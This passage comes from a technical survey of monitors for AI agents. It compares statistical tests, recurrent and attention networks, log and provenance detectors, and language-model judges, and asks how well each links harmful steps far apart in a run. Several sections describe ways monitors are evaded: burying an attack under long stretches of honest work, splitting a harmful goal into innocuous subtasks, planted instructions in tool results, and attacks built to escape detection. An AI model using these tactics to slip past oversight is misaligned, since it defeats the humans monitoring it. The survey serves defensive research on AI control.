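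A test that uses a counter comes arbitrarily close to this limit. The counter moves up one state on the strongest evidence of harm, down one on the strongest evidence of honesty, and otherwise stays where it is. Once it reaches either end, it leaves only at random, with a small probability, so it spends nearly all its time at the ends, where it is most often right.

In the agent example, where suspicious steps make up 0.1% of steps in harmless runs and 0.5% in harmful ones, a counter with seven states brings the error rate below 1% and needs less than three bits of memory. But the formula assumes unlimited time. Every ordinary step moves the counter down, so climbing from the bottom to the top takes about six suspicious steps in a row, which would take more than 60 trillion steps on average in a harmful run. A monitor for real runs should use a few more bits for a finer scale, as CUSUM does.

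An agent that adapts to the monitor is harder to detect. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) let an adversary watch the counter and choose from a fixed set of ways to generate each observation. They proved that with one extra state, the monitor can do as well against this adversary as it would against one that always uses the option that is hardest to detect. However, if one of the harmful options looks exactly like honest work, γ is 1 and the error rate is 50% with any amount of memory.

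### When no single step is suspicious

In the running example, the agent is allowed to read confidential files and send external messages. If both steps are equally common in harmful and honest runs, each has a log-likelihood ratio of zero, so their sum, average and maximum are also zero and cannot raise an alarm. Even if both steps score slightly above zero, their sum is the same whether the agent sends the message before or after reading the files. Similarly, the misspelled "Northfeild" address looks suspicious only when compared with the address from step 12.

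Learning an unknown relation from examples can take far more memory than counting does. Berg and colleagues describe a result by Raz about a learner that sees examples of *d* bits, each labeled with whether the bits in a hidden subset add up to an even or odd number, and must learn to predict the label. A learner with fewer than *d*²/25 bits of memory needs at least 2^(*d*/25) examples. For *d* = 1,000, the learner needs at least 40,000 bits of memory or about a trillion examples.

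If a model of the relation already exists, the monitor can score each step in light of everything before it:

λₜ = ln [*p*₁(*x*ₜ given earlier steps) / *p*₀(*x*ₜ given earlier steps)]

The sum of these ratios equals the evidence in the whole run, even when the steps depend on one another. In the running example, the message gets a high ratio because of the earlier read, and nearly all the evidence comes from the message step. But the model that supplies the probabilities needs information about the read. Sadhuka and colleagues' scores come from models that take the trajectory so far as input. If such a model received only the last ten steps, adding up its scores could not recover a link to a file the agent had read 51 steps earlier.

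## Recurrent networks and attention models trained on sequences

A neural network can learn from examples which parts of the past to remember, so its designer doesn't have to list the important facts in advance. Of the two main designs, a recurrent network rewrites a fixed-size summary after every step, while an attention model stores a record of every earlier step and searches those records as needed. Either could connect a message to a file the agent read hundreds of steps earlier. But networks learn little about such connections from ordinary training data, and most published tests don't require them.

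### Rewriting a state of fixed size

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, *h*, from step to step. When step *x*ₜ arrives, the network computes a new list from the old list and the new step:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

Training sets the weights inside *f*. In the earliest designs, *f* mixed all the numbers together at every step, and old information soon disappeared. Later designs added gates to protect it. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), each number in the list changes by the rule

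*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ *c*ₜ

Here *c*ₜ is a proposed new value, and the gate *z*ₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it replaces the old value. The network computes both from the new step and the old list. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design, has separate gates for erasing and writing.

In the running example (r, then 50 w's, then e), the network needs to store only one number. It has to set the number to 1 at the r and keep the gate shut at every w, so that the number is still 1 when the agent proposes the e, however long the gap.

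Trained gates rarely shut completely. If a gate stays open by 0.01 at each step and the proposed value is 0, the stored number falls to 0.61 of its starting value after 50 steps and to 0.007 after 500. An exponential average fades in the same way, but a trained gate can respond to the content of each step. The network can hold one number almost unchanged for the whole run while it rewrites another at every step.

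State-space models use a linear update, *h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ. Some recent ones, such as Mamba, compute *A*ₜ and *B*ₜ from the current step, which gives them something like gates. Because the update is linear in *h*, a computer can process many steps of a training sequence in parallel, which makes training on long sequences faster.

### Looking up earlier steps

An attention model computes two lists of numbers for every step *i* and stores them: a key *k*ᵢ, which it uses for searching, and a value *v*ᵢ, which holds the content. At step *t* it computes a query *q*ₜ and compares it with every stored key:

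weight of step *i* = exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*)

The number *d* is the length of each key. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Transformers stack many layers of this kind.

In the running example, the query at e could match the key of any r. The distance to the r doesn't matter in the formula, but the r shares the weight with every w. To get 90% of the weight against 50 w's, the r's score has to exceed theirs by ln 450, or about 6.1. Against 5,000 w's, it has to exceed theirs by about 10.7. A model trained only on short runs may have learned a margin too small for long ones.

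An attention layer's output is a sum over the earlier steps, so shuffling those steps doesn't change it. Transformers therefore need extra information about each step's position when order matters.

The two designs differ most in cost:

| | Recurrent network | Attention model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory after *T* steps | Constant | Proportional to *T* |
| Work to process step *T* | Constant | Proportional to *T* |
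| Work for the whole run | Proportional to *T* | Proportional to *T*² |

A recurrent network processes a 500-step run in 500 updates, while an attention layer makes about 125,000 comparisons. For a 5,000-step run, the figures are 5,000 and 12.5 million. The gap is wider for models that process the full text of each step. If each step contains 1,000 tokens, a 500-step run has 500,000 tokens, and each attention layer makes about 125 billion comparisons.

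### Why training rarely teaches a rare dependency

A network learns by making small corrections to its weights that reduce its error on the training data, so a fact that seldom affects the error leads to few corrections. In the earlier variable-order example, remembering the confidential read reduced the error by only 0.0145 bits per honest example, whereas learning which tool usually follows which may reduce it by a whole bit.

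Labelled examples of harm give a stronger signal but are usually scarce. If ten runs out of 10,000 contain a read followed by a leak, the network can fit all ten by memorising an incidental detail, such as a file name that appears in them.

Recurrent networks also have trouble learning links between distant steps. To learn to store the r, the network has to pass a correction from the error at e back through the 50 steps in between, and each step multiplies the correction by some factor. With a factor of 0.9, about 0.5% of the correction arrives. A new network's gates usually start half open, which gives a factor of 0.5 and leaves about 10⁻¹⁵ of the correction. Developers also often cut long training sequences into pieces and stop the corrections at each cut.

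Attention connects the e directly to the r, so the correction doesn't have to pass through the steps between them. But an untrained attention model spreads its weight almost evenly, so the r starts with about 2% of the weight in the running example and less in a longer run.

A designer can avoid much of this by adding artificial runs that vary the number of steps between a read and a leak. This works only for kinds of harm the designer has already thought of, and a hand-designed safety state has the same limitation.

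### An address among many

The two designs differ most in *matching*. To catch the misspelled "Northfeild" address at step 400, a monitor needs the exact address from step 12. A recurrent network with a state of 1,024 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, holds at most 16,384 bits, enough for 68 addresses of 240 bits each and almost nothing else. One search of a supplier database can return more addresses than that, and the network cannot predict at step 12 which one will matter.

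An attention model that reads the full text can still access the original address at step 400. It must match the new address to the similar earlier one and detect the two swapped letters. It is unlikely to learn this unless its training data includes nearly identical addresses. The model also loses the advantage of having the full text if another program first condenses each step into a single list of numbers, because two letters in a long email may barely change that list.

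### Long inputs in text and DNA

Language models show that networks can learn to use distant context given enough data. But Fang and colleagues found that that context makes a large difference for only a small share of tokens.

Chen and colleagues measured the information shared by a text's two halves and found that it grew with the text's length. If it grew with the square root of length, a recurrent network would need ten times as much state for a text 100 times as long. A state of fixed size must therefore become too small at some length, although a large one may be enough for every run an operator cares about. An attention model, by contrast, stores more as the text gets longer.

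In biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome and the Arc Institute's Evo 2 accept DNA sequences of up to a million bases, but a model that accepts a long input may not use the far end of it. A tester can check by shortening the input or scrambling the distant part and seeing whether the predictions get worse. Comparing models also helps. On DNALongBench's five tasks, which have inputs of up to a million bases, models built for each task did better than general DNA models that could also read long sequences. A claim that a monitor "reads the whole trajectory" needs the same kind of test, with the early steps removed.

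### Log data sets that don't need order

DeepLog, published in 2017, became a standard example of a recurrent network in anomaly detection. It trains an LSTM on normal logs to predict the next event from the past few, and flags an event that isn't among the most likely candidates. It separately checks the values in each type of message, such as a time or a size. The LSTM reads only a short window of events before each prediction, so its recurrent state can't carry information from events before that window.

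Many later detectors used larger networks and reported high scores on a few public data sets. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023), in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, examined six of these data sets and concluded that most of the anomalies had no direct connection to the order of events. Their accompanying code, *anomaly detection log datasets*, includes several very simple detectors. On HDFS, a set of logs from a distributed file system, these detectors trained on 1% of the normal sequences and gave the following results:

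| What the detector checks | Anomalous sequences caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Event types missing from training | 36.0% | 0.02% |
| How often each event type occurs | 99.0% | 0.25% |
| Pairs of consecutive events | 80.4% | 0.24% |
| Triples of consecutive events | 93.3% | 0.59% |

The detector that ignored order did best. The HDFS dataset contains 26,814 different sequences but only 666 different sets of event counts. The three most common normal sequences consist of the same 22 events and differ only in where one event falls among the first four. A detector that tracks order has to learn all these harmless variations.

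Anomalies are even easier to detect in BGL, a set of supercomputer logs. Flagging every event type that was missing from training flagged 99.95% of the anomalous events and 0.11% of the normal ones. The labels partly explain this. Researchers cut the BGL and Thunderbird logs into windows and count a window as abnormal if any one message in it is, as *ContraLog* (2026) describes. *ContraLog*, which presents a new detector, still uses these data sets.

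A more direct test is to remove order from a network that can use it. Wu, Li and Khomh (2024), in *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?*, trained a transformer with and without information about each message's position. They measured F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct and ranges from 0 to 1:

| Data set | F1 without order | F1 with order |
|---|---|---|
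| HDFS | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| BGL | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| Spirit | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Thunderbird | 0.992 | 0.986 |

(The first Spirit figure must be wrong, or else the precision and recall published with it are, since those give 0.944.)

Attention was still useful in this study. When sequences ranged from 128 to 512 messages, a version of the transformer that was given the timing of messages but not their wording reached an F1 of 0.915 on BGL. The simpler classifiers, which used only event counts, reached at most 0.612. The transformer's advantage may come from picking out one revealing message among hundreds, which is different from linking two messages that are each harmless on their own.

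High scores on these logs are therefore weak evidence that a network can detect harm from the order of actions. A network could score above 0.99 without distinguishing "read, then send" from "send, then read".

### Graphs for intrusions that last weeks

Some intrusions last for weeks, and a computer can record millions of events in that time. A provenance graph organizes those events by what they touched instead of when they happened. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are interactions between them, such as a process writing to a file. Suppose an intruder's process saves a program to disk and another process runs it three weeks later. Millions of log entries separate the two events, but in the graph both edges meet at the same file. A detector that examines only a node's immediate neighbours can therefore process the two events together.

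This approach suits the *combination* pattern when the pieces share files. It suits the running example less well, because the edges for the r and the e meet at the agent's node along with the edges for everything else the agent has done. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) describe this as dependence explosion, in which long-running processes build up dense, noisy histories.

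Researchers have tried many ways of condensing these graphs. Unicorn keeps compact running sketches of a growing graph, and Kairos trains a network to model how the graph changes over time. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain the design of Orthrus, which they helped to build:

1. It converts the text that describes each node, such as a file path, into a list of numbers.
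2. It combines each node's latest activity with that of its neighbours, using attention.
3. It predicts the type of system call on each edge. A poor prediction gives a high anomaly score.
4. It flags nodes whose scores exceed the highest score in a set of held-out normal data, and keeps the group with the highest scores.
5. It traces causes and effects from those nodes to reconstruct the attack.

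Earlier detectors often flagged thousands of nodes at once. Bilot and Pasquier describe a manual check of data sets from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that found only 41 to 123 malicious nodes in each.

To test how much of this complexity was necessary, the same group rebuilt eight leading detectors in one framework and compared them with simpler designs (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Sometimes Simpler is Better*). Velox, a small neural network, matched or beat the best of them on five of seven DARPA data sets. It predicts the type of system call between the two ends of an edge, using only the text that describes those ends. Bilot and Pasquier report that on one data set with three attacks, only Orthrus and Velox found all three with high precision, and Velox needed far less time and memory.

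Velox scores each edge separately, so it doesn't use earlier events. If it can find a multi-stage attack, at least one stage must look strange in isolation. Bilot and Pasquier themselves question how realistic the data is, because the normal activity is artificial and the attacks are conspicuous.

Guerra and colleagues went a step further and tested a plain list of the program names and paths that occur in the training data. It flags any process that isn't on the list. They compared it with four trained detectors, including their own, Theseus, and measured how well each identified the processes involved in an attack:

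| Data set | List of known names, F1 | Orthrus, F1 | Velox, F1 | Magic, F1 | Theseus, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.251 |

A detector with a low F1 can still catch an attack. On Cadets, Velox found very few of the processes involved, but 88% of the processes it flagged were malicious, which could be enough to start an investigation.

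Theia is a partial exception to the success of the list. Its logs describe processes and files most fully, and on them Theseus ranked malicious processes far better than the other trained detectors. Lowering Theseus's threshold to 60% of the calibrated value raised its F1 to 0.623, well above the list's, but an operator with no labelled attacks could not have known that 60% was a good choice. Results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.186 in Theseus's F1 on Theia. *PIDSMaker* (2026) points out that most studies in this field report only one run.

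Theseus builds a separate graph for every 15 minutes of activity, combines each node with its immediate neighbours, and compares the nodes within that graph. It carries no information from one graph to the next, so its good result on Theia isn't evidence for long memory either.

Outside these data sets, *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) tested five leading detectors in industrial settings and found that they performed poorly against real attacks. A list of known names also fails completely if the attacker uses only programs already on the machine. It fails for the same reason against an agent that misuses its permitted tools, since every tool the agent calls is on the list.

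### DreamGuard: a recurrent state for agents

DreamGuard applies a recurrent network to AI agents and checks each action before it takes effect. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, designed it to avoid the cost of having a language model reread a growing transcript. At each step it works as follows:

1. A small language model, which stays fixed, converts the task instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of 2,560 numbers.
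2. A GRU with a state of 1,024 numbers combines them with what it has kept from earlier steps.
3. The network predicts the state that would follow the action. From this it computes an immediate-hazard score, for harm that the action itself would cause, and a prefix-risk score, for signs that the run is heading towards harm.
4. It averages the prefix-risk score over recent steps and combines the result with the hazard score. If either the hazard score or the combined score reaches its threshold, the monitor stops the action.

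A check takes 25 milliseconds on average. GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about each action, took more than five seconds in the same tests.

The training targets for the prefix-risk score fade with distance. For a step that comes *n* steps before the first hazard, the target is

exp(−(*n* − 1)/1.5) for *n* = 1, 2 or 3, and 0 for anything earlier

The last three steps before a hazard therefore have targets of 0.26, 0.51 and 1. In the running example, the r comes 51 steps before the e, so its target is 0, the same as for a harmless step. That is reasonable for a warning score, since most reads don't lead to a hazard. The GRU could still keep information about the r in its hidden state and use it to raise the hazard score when the agent proposes the e.

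The way DreamGuard is trained makes its GRU less likely to retain safety-relevant facts over many steps. The GRU first learns what to store while the network is trained to predict the next observation. Lin and colleagues then freeze it while they train the risk scores, so the safety labels don't affect which facts it keeps. A record that the agent read confidential data may not help predict observations 50 steps later, and if it doesn't, the GRU is unlikely to have learned to retain it.

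On Dhodapkar and Pishori's SafetyDrift data, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, an average of 3.63 steps ahead, and flagged 3.7% of safe runs. These percentages match 26 of 27 unsafe runs and one of 27 safe runs, so the test set was probably small. The runs were short, averaging about eight steps.

DreamGuard may achieve this result by recognising the task rather than through memory. SafetyDrift's runs cover only 40 tasks, and Lin and colleagues split the data by run, so most tasks in the test set probably also occur in the training set. DreamGuard also receives the task instruction as input. The earlier analysis of SafetyDrift showed that the type of task alone predicts most violations in this data, so a network that recognised the task could raise an alarm at the first step. Testing on tasks kept entirely out of training would rule this out.

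DreamGuard performed worse on data it hadn't trained on. On ASSE-Security, a set of agent runs that includes data leaks and planted instructions, it caught 77.2% of unsafe runs but only 34.8% before the first hazard. On AgentDojo, it caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 29.4% of safe ones.

Lin and colleagues tested the value of the recurrent state only on ASSE-Security, where runs average about six turns:

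| Version | Unsafe runs caught | False positive rate | Caught before the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamGuard | 77.2% | 9.8% | 34.8% |
| Without the recurrent state | 100% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Without averaging over recent steps | 70.1% | 10.9% | 34.2% |

The version without a recurrent state flagged nearly everything. This could mean that the network needs history to recognise harmless runs, or that the threshold chosen on SafetyDrift was far too low for this version on different data. Comparing the two versions at the same false positive rate would distinguish these explanations. In either case, the test measures memory over only a few steps.

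In one of the paper's examples, an agent was fixing a vulnerable software package. The combined score rose to 0.34 when the agent read the vulnerability report, but four steps later it had faded to 0.005. The alarm came only when the agent proposed a request to an outside website, which the labels mark as the first hazard, and the score jumped to 0.92. The GRU may have kept some trace of the report, but the score doesn't show it. Recording the score with progressively longer stretches of ordinary work between the read and the request would show how long such a trace lasts.

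In a live test on 100 cases with an agent built on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard raised the share of unsafe cases that ended safely from 18.75% to 72.92%. The share of harmless cases in which the agent remained useful fell from 94.23% to 90.38%. Lin and colleagues limited these runs to six steps.

### TRACES: learning from labels on whole runs

Labelling the exact step at which a run becomes dangerous is slow, and people often disagree about it. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor with only one label per run, safe or unsafe. A separate language model reads the agent's steps, and the monitor compares that model's internal activations with eight patterns learned from earlier runs. One pattern appears when an agent gets irrelevant search results and carries on regardless. A GRU with a state of 256 numbers then tracks how the matches change over the run and gives a risk score after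 each step.

Training pushes the monitor's score down at every step of a safe run. In an unsafe run it pushes the score up, with little weight on early steps, which may contain no evidence yet, and more on later ones. Giving every step of an unsafe run the same "unsafe" label caused many false early alarms, reducing the share of early alerts that were correct from 75.9% to 56.6%.

Li and colleagues also replaced the GRU with a network that scores each step separately and pools the highest scores. They tested both versions on ATBench, a collection of 1,000 agent runs with about nine turns each:

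| Measure | With the GRU | Separate step scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on complete runs | 85.5% | 77.0% |
| Recall on complete runs | 91.9% | 61.6% |
| Early alerts that were correct | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Ranking of partial runs (0.5 is chance) | 0.779 | 0.761 |

The GRU clearly helped once the run was complete, but its benefit during the run is less certain. The two versions are nearly equal on the last measure, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It gives the chance that an unsafe run scores higher than a safe one, averaged over points from 20% to 80% of the way through. The version without the GRU raised fewer early alarms, but almost all of them were correct, so part of the gap in recall may come from where each version's threshold fell.

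TRACES's performance depends heavily on its training data. When Li and colleagues trained it on runs from ASSE-Security, it reached an F1 of 0.956 to 0.982 on other runs from that collection. When Lin and colleagues trained it on SafetyDrift, its F1 on ASSE-Security was 0.707, and it caught only 16.2% of unsafe runs in another collection of attacks. To train such a monitor to link steps 400 apart, an operator would probably need labelled runs of that length that contain the kinds of harm it is meant to catch.

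## Language models that read the whole transcript

A general-purpose language model can monitor agents without training on labelled runs. The operator gives it the trajectory as text, describes what counts as harm, and asks for a verdict or a score. Its general training included many descriptions of fraud, sabotage and data leaks, so it may recognise a harmful sequence that nobody has listed in advance. Because it reads the entire record, it doesn't have to decide at step 12 what will matter at step 400. In the running example, the text contains both the r and the e. In tests, though, models often overlook evidence in the text, and many overlook more of it as the text gets longer.

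### Choosing the text and the question

A monitor can look effective even when its prompt leaves out the evidence. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into the runs of a simulated support desk. A judge model with 14 billion parameters was first given only the request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was the same with or without them. It flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with these faults, but it flagged faultless runs just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 clean runs.

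Some records are longer than a model's context window, the most text it can read at once. *Transect* (Pilditch and Voudouris, 2026) analysed a single test of AI research skills that produced almost 13 million tokens. For a model with a context window of a million tokens, this record would have to be split into at least 13 parts. If a step in the first part was linked to one in the last, no part would contain both.

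### More misses in longer transcripts

Programmers noticed that models get worse as their input grows, well before it fills the context window. A Hacker News commenter coined the term "context rot" in June 2025 (recorded in Willison, 2025). A month later, *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models on deliberately simple tasks, such as copying out a series of repeated words. The models became less reliable as the input grew, though not at a steady rate.

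In May 2026, Martin and Roger tested monitors for the same weakness in *Classifier Context Rot*. Transcripts of programming agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, they note, while earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. They built long transcripts in two ways:

- **Padding.** They took transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall, from a collection called MonitorBench, and joined them to harmless transcripts from Claude Code. The harmless work came either before the attack or on both sides of it.
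- **Insertion.** They took a harmless Claude Code transcript and added a malicious command to one of the agent's own commands. The addition either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded a script and ran it.

The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each read the transcript once, with a prompt similar to the one Anthropic uses to check transcripts automatically after the fact, and answered true or false. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

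After 800,000 tokens of harmless work, the monitors missed the firewall attacks 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. For example, a monitor that misses 1% of attacks in short transcripts would miss between 2% and 30% in long ones. The inserted commands were much more obvious, but none of the three models caught them all in the long transcripts.

Attacks in the middle of a transcript were the hardest to detect. With 500,000 harmless tokens before a firewall attack and 100,000 after it, a model without extended thinking (reasoning before the answer) caught only 5% of the attacks. Recall fell far less for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. More reasoning usually raised recall, but a larger reasoning allowance didn't help GPT-5.4 when the harmless tokens came first, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the extra allowance.

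The monitors' true-or-false answers make it hard to tell why they missed more attacks. A model might fail to detect the attack, or it might detect it but require stronger evidence before labeling a very long and mostly harmless transcript harmful. In the second case, its false positive rate would fall too, and the operator could recover some of the lost recall with a more sensitive prompt. Martin and Roger did not measure false positive rates precisely enough to separate these explanations. For the same reason, they advise against comparing the three models.

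Some models handle long transcripts much better than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns, with the decisive detail in the middle. When the monitors had all the values they needed and the rule for judging them, five stayed level or improved by up to 9 percentage points as the sessions grew. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance, a drop that their nearly perfect results on short sessions did not predict. In other conditions, harmful and harmless sessions gave the monitor exactly the same evidence, and accuracy was about 50% at both short and long lengths, as the theory of statistical distance implies.

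An agent with bad aims could exploit this weakness by doing 800,000 tokens of honest work before attempting an attack that the monitor would have caught in the first hour of the session. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since this study, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the exact figures are out of date. An operator would need to repeat the test with the model it uses, on transcripts as long as those its agents produce.

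### Repeated checks, reminders and fine-tuning

One remedy is to run the monitor at several points during the task, each time on the whole transcript so far. An attack in the middle of the finished transcript can then be caught when it is still near the end of a shorter one. Martin and Roger found that more frequent checks helped for this reason.

A monitor that rereads the transcript from the start every 100,000 tokens reads 3.6 million tokens over an 800,000-token run, 4.5 times as many as if it read the transcript once at the end. Checking after every action would require far more reading, so Martin and Roger also considered checking only a sample of the actions. More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm.

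Martin and Roger added a note after each tool call in the transcript, reminding the monitor to look for malicious actions. The notes helped the monitor catch the obvious inserted commands, but not the firewall attacks when these had 300,000 tokens of padding on each side.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, did little. They trained GPT-4.1 on inputs of up to 65,000 tokens, using two kinds of data. The first was real transcripts with invented one-line attacks added. The model became much better at finding similar insertions, but its improvement on the padded firewall attacks was not statistically significant. The second was artificial records, such as a log of company spending, with a policy stating which employees needed approval for which transactions. The model had to connect a rule with entries elsewhere in the text, much as a monitor must to detect spread-out harm.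 Training on these records helped slightly with the insertions but made the model worse on the firewall attacks. More varied logs didn't help either.

Each attack in this study took up only a short section of the transcript. The padding made the attacks harder to find, but a monitor that found the right section had all the evidence it needed. Martin and Roger suggest that attacks spread over the full transcript could be even harder to catch, and they leave this to future work.

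Their remedies would probably help less with such attacks. In the running example, a check just after the agent proposes the e puts that step at the end of the text, but the r is still 51 steps back, or about 51,000 tokens if each step contains 1,000. If 800 steps separated the two, the r would be about 800,000 tokens back, however often the monitor checks. A reminder to look for malicious actions doesn't point to the r either, because the agent is allowed to read the file.

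Some evidence suggests that models lose track of facts that change over a long conversation. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models had to track a changing state over 100 turns. When they were given the full history, their accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns. These models were doing a task rather than monitoring an agent, but a monitor faces a similar problem when it tracks which files an agent has read or which payments it has made.

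### The harm window

Most tests give a monitor credit for flagging a harmful run at any point. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also measures whether the first alarm comes at a useful time. It defines a harm window for each harmful run, which opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes with the tool call that carries out the overall goal. A monitor earns credit only if its first alarm falls inside the window.

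In one of their runs, which has 72 messages numbered from 0, a user leads an agent through a theft of company data in small requests:

| Message | What the agent does | An alarm here would be |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts an email to trick employees into revealing their passwords | Too early |
| 25 | Commits to sending it | In time |
| 51 | Logs in with a stolen password | In time |
| 68 | Emails the company's financial data to the attacker | In time |
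| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Too late |

The benchmark contains about 6,200 runs. In 1,165 of them a user makes a series of requests, and in half of these the requests add up to something harmful. Another 582 harmful runs have unrelated harmless requests mixed in. In 1,644 runs the agent refuses to continue at some point. In the remaining 2,828, a tool's results contain planted malicious instructions, which the agent either follows or ignores. One model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, wrote the agents' messages and invented the tools' results.

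Claude Opus 5 marked where the harm begins in the runs built from separate requests. GPT-5.6 Sol independently marked 40 of the same runs and chose exactly the same message in 27. An alarm can therefore fall outside the window because the label is debatable.

### How much the history adds

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. Comparing four of them shows the effect of giving a monitor more of the past:

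- **Current message** reads only the agent's latest message and rates the action in it.
- **Full history, tasks** reads everything so far and rates how malicious the tasks are when taken together.
- **Full history, action** reads everything so far but rates only the agent's latest action.
- **Quotations** uses two steps. A model picks out at least five revealing quotations from the history, and a second call rates the agent from these and the user's first message alone.

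The results below are for Gemma 4 as the monitor, on runs in which the user splits a harmful goal into separate requests, with and without harmless ones in between. The ranking score doesn't depend on a threshold. The next two columns use a threshold that keeps the false positive rate on the test runs at or below 10%. The last column uses a threshold fixed beforehand on separate harmless runs.

| Monitor | Ranking (0.5 is chance) | Harmful runs flagged | First alarm in window | First alarm in window, threshold fixed beforehand |
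|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Full history, tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| Full history, action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% |
| Quotations | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% |

Seeing the full history clearly helped the monitor recognise harmful runs. But a monitor that saw one message at a time still flagged 78.4% of them, so most of these runs contain at least one step that looks harmful on its own, such as logging in with a stolen password. No step in the running example does, so this monitor would have nothing to flag. The benchmark therefore probably understates how much history matters when each step looks harmless on its own.

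The monitor that rated the tasks together flagged the most harmful runs but placed the fewest first alarms inside the window. Its first alarm often came one message too early, because it flagged the user's request before the agent had agreed to it. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores for the agent's own messages, its share of well-timed alarms rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

Nearly all the other badly timed alarms were also early. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email or searching for a target's passwords. An operator might well want an alarm at that stage, so an alarm before the window isn't always a mistake. The window also suits a monitor without history, because it opens at the first action that is harmful in itself, the kind of action such a monitor can recognise.

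With the threshold fixed beforehand, the current-message monitor overtook the one that rated the latest action in light of the full history. The full-history monitor fell behind because its alarms often came too early. It still flagged 96% of harmful runs, but in 74% of harmful runs its first alarm came before the window. The order changed with Qwen3.6 27B, where the full-history action monitor scored 39.5%, the quotation monitor 37.5%, and the current-message monitor 36.4%. These differences are too small and too dependent on the threshold to show that one design is best.

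GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest monitor model in the comparison, improved less when given the history. On runs without added harmless requests, it flagged 90.0% of harmful runs from the current message alone and 96.1% when it rated the latest action with the full history. Its first alarm fell inside the window in 41.4% of runs with the current message alone and 49.2% with the full history.

### Harmless steps in between

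Mixing unrelated work into a harmful sequence used to be an effective way to hide it. In 2025, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* split 50 harmful tasks into subtasks that looked harmless, which could lower GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%. Language models acting as monitors identified the malicious intent with up to 86% accuracy, but their accuracy fell drastically when the researchers added unrelated subtasks. Better prompts and groups of monitors didn't reliably help.

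In the 2026 benchmark, the same trick had little effect. Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with probability one half, which lengthened the average harmful run from 30 messages to 42. With Gemma 4, recall fell by 1 to 5 percentage points for every monitor that could meet the 10% limit on false positives. The quotation monitor still had the highest rate of well-timed alarms, at 48%, followed by the full-history action monitor at 41% and the current-message monitor at 32%.

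Newer models may be harder to distract. The harmful requests were also poorly disguised, since a typical harmful task has seven requests and gained only about three harmless ones. Adding twelve messages is a very different test from adding 800,000 tokens, and neither study placed the essential steps of an attack hundreds of steps apart.

### Judging the action or the conversation

A monitor that reads the whole transcript also reads text that the agent never acted on. In the runs with planted instructions, the malicious text appears whether or not the agent obeys it. When Gemma 4 rated each task as a whole, it could barely distinguish agents that obeyed the instructions from agents that ignored them, with a ranking score of 0.521. The same model scored 0.985 when it was given the same history and asked about the agent's latest action.

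Refusals caused similar confusion. When an agent refused at the first harmful step, GPT-5.6 Luna still flagged 82% of runs when asked to rate the tasks and 35% when asked to rate the latest action. Longer runs are likely to contain more suspicious material that did no harm, such as a scam email in an inbox, so the wording of the question probably matters more in them.

False alarms remain a serious obstacle in all these tests. A false positive rate of 10% is far too high when harmful runs are rare. Pramod and colleagues considered a limit of 2% instead. No threshold met that limit for five of the six combinations of attack type and single-prompt monitor they tested with Gemma 4, because too many harmless runs received the highest scores.

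The agents in this benchmark also did not try to avoid the monitor. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks designed to escape detection. Half of these attacks got past a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 in all ten attempts, at a 1% false positive rate.

### Finding the step that went wrong

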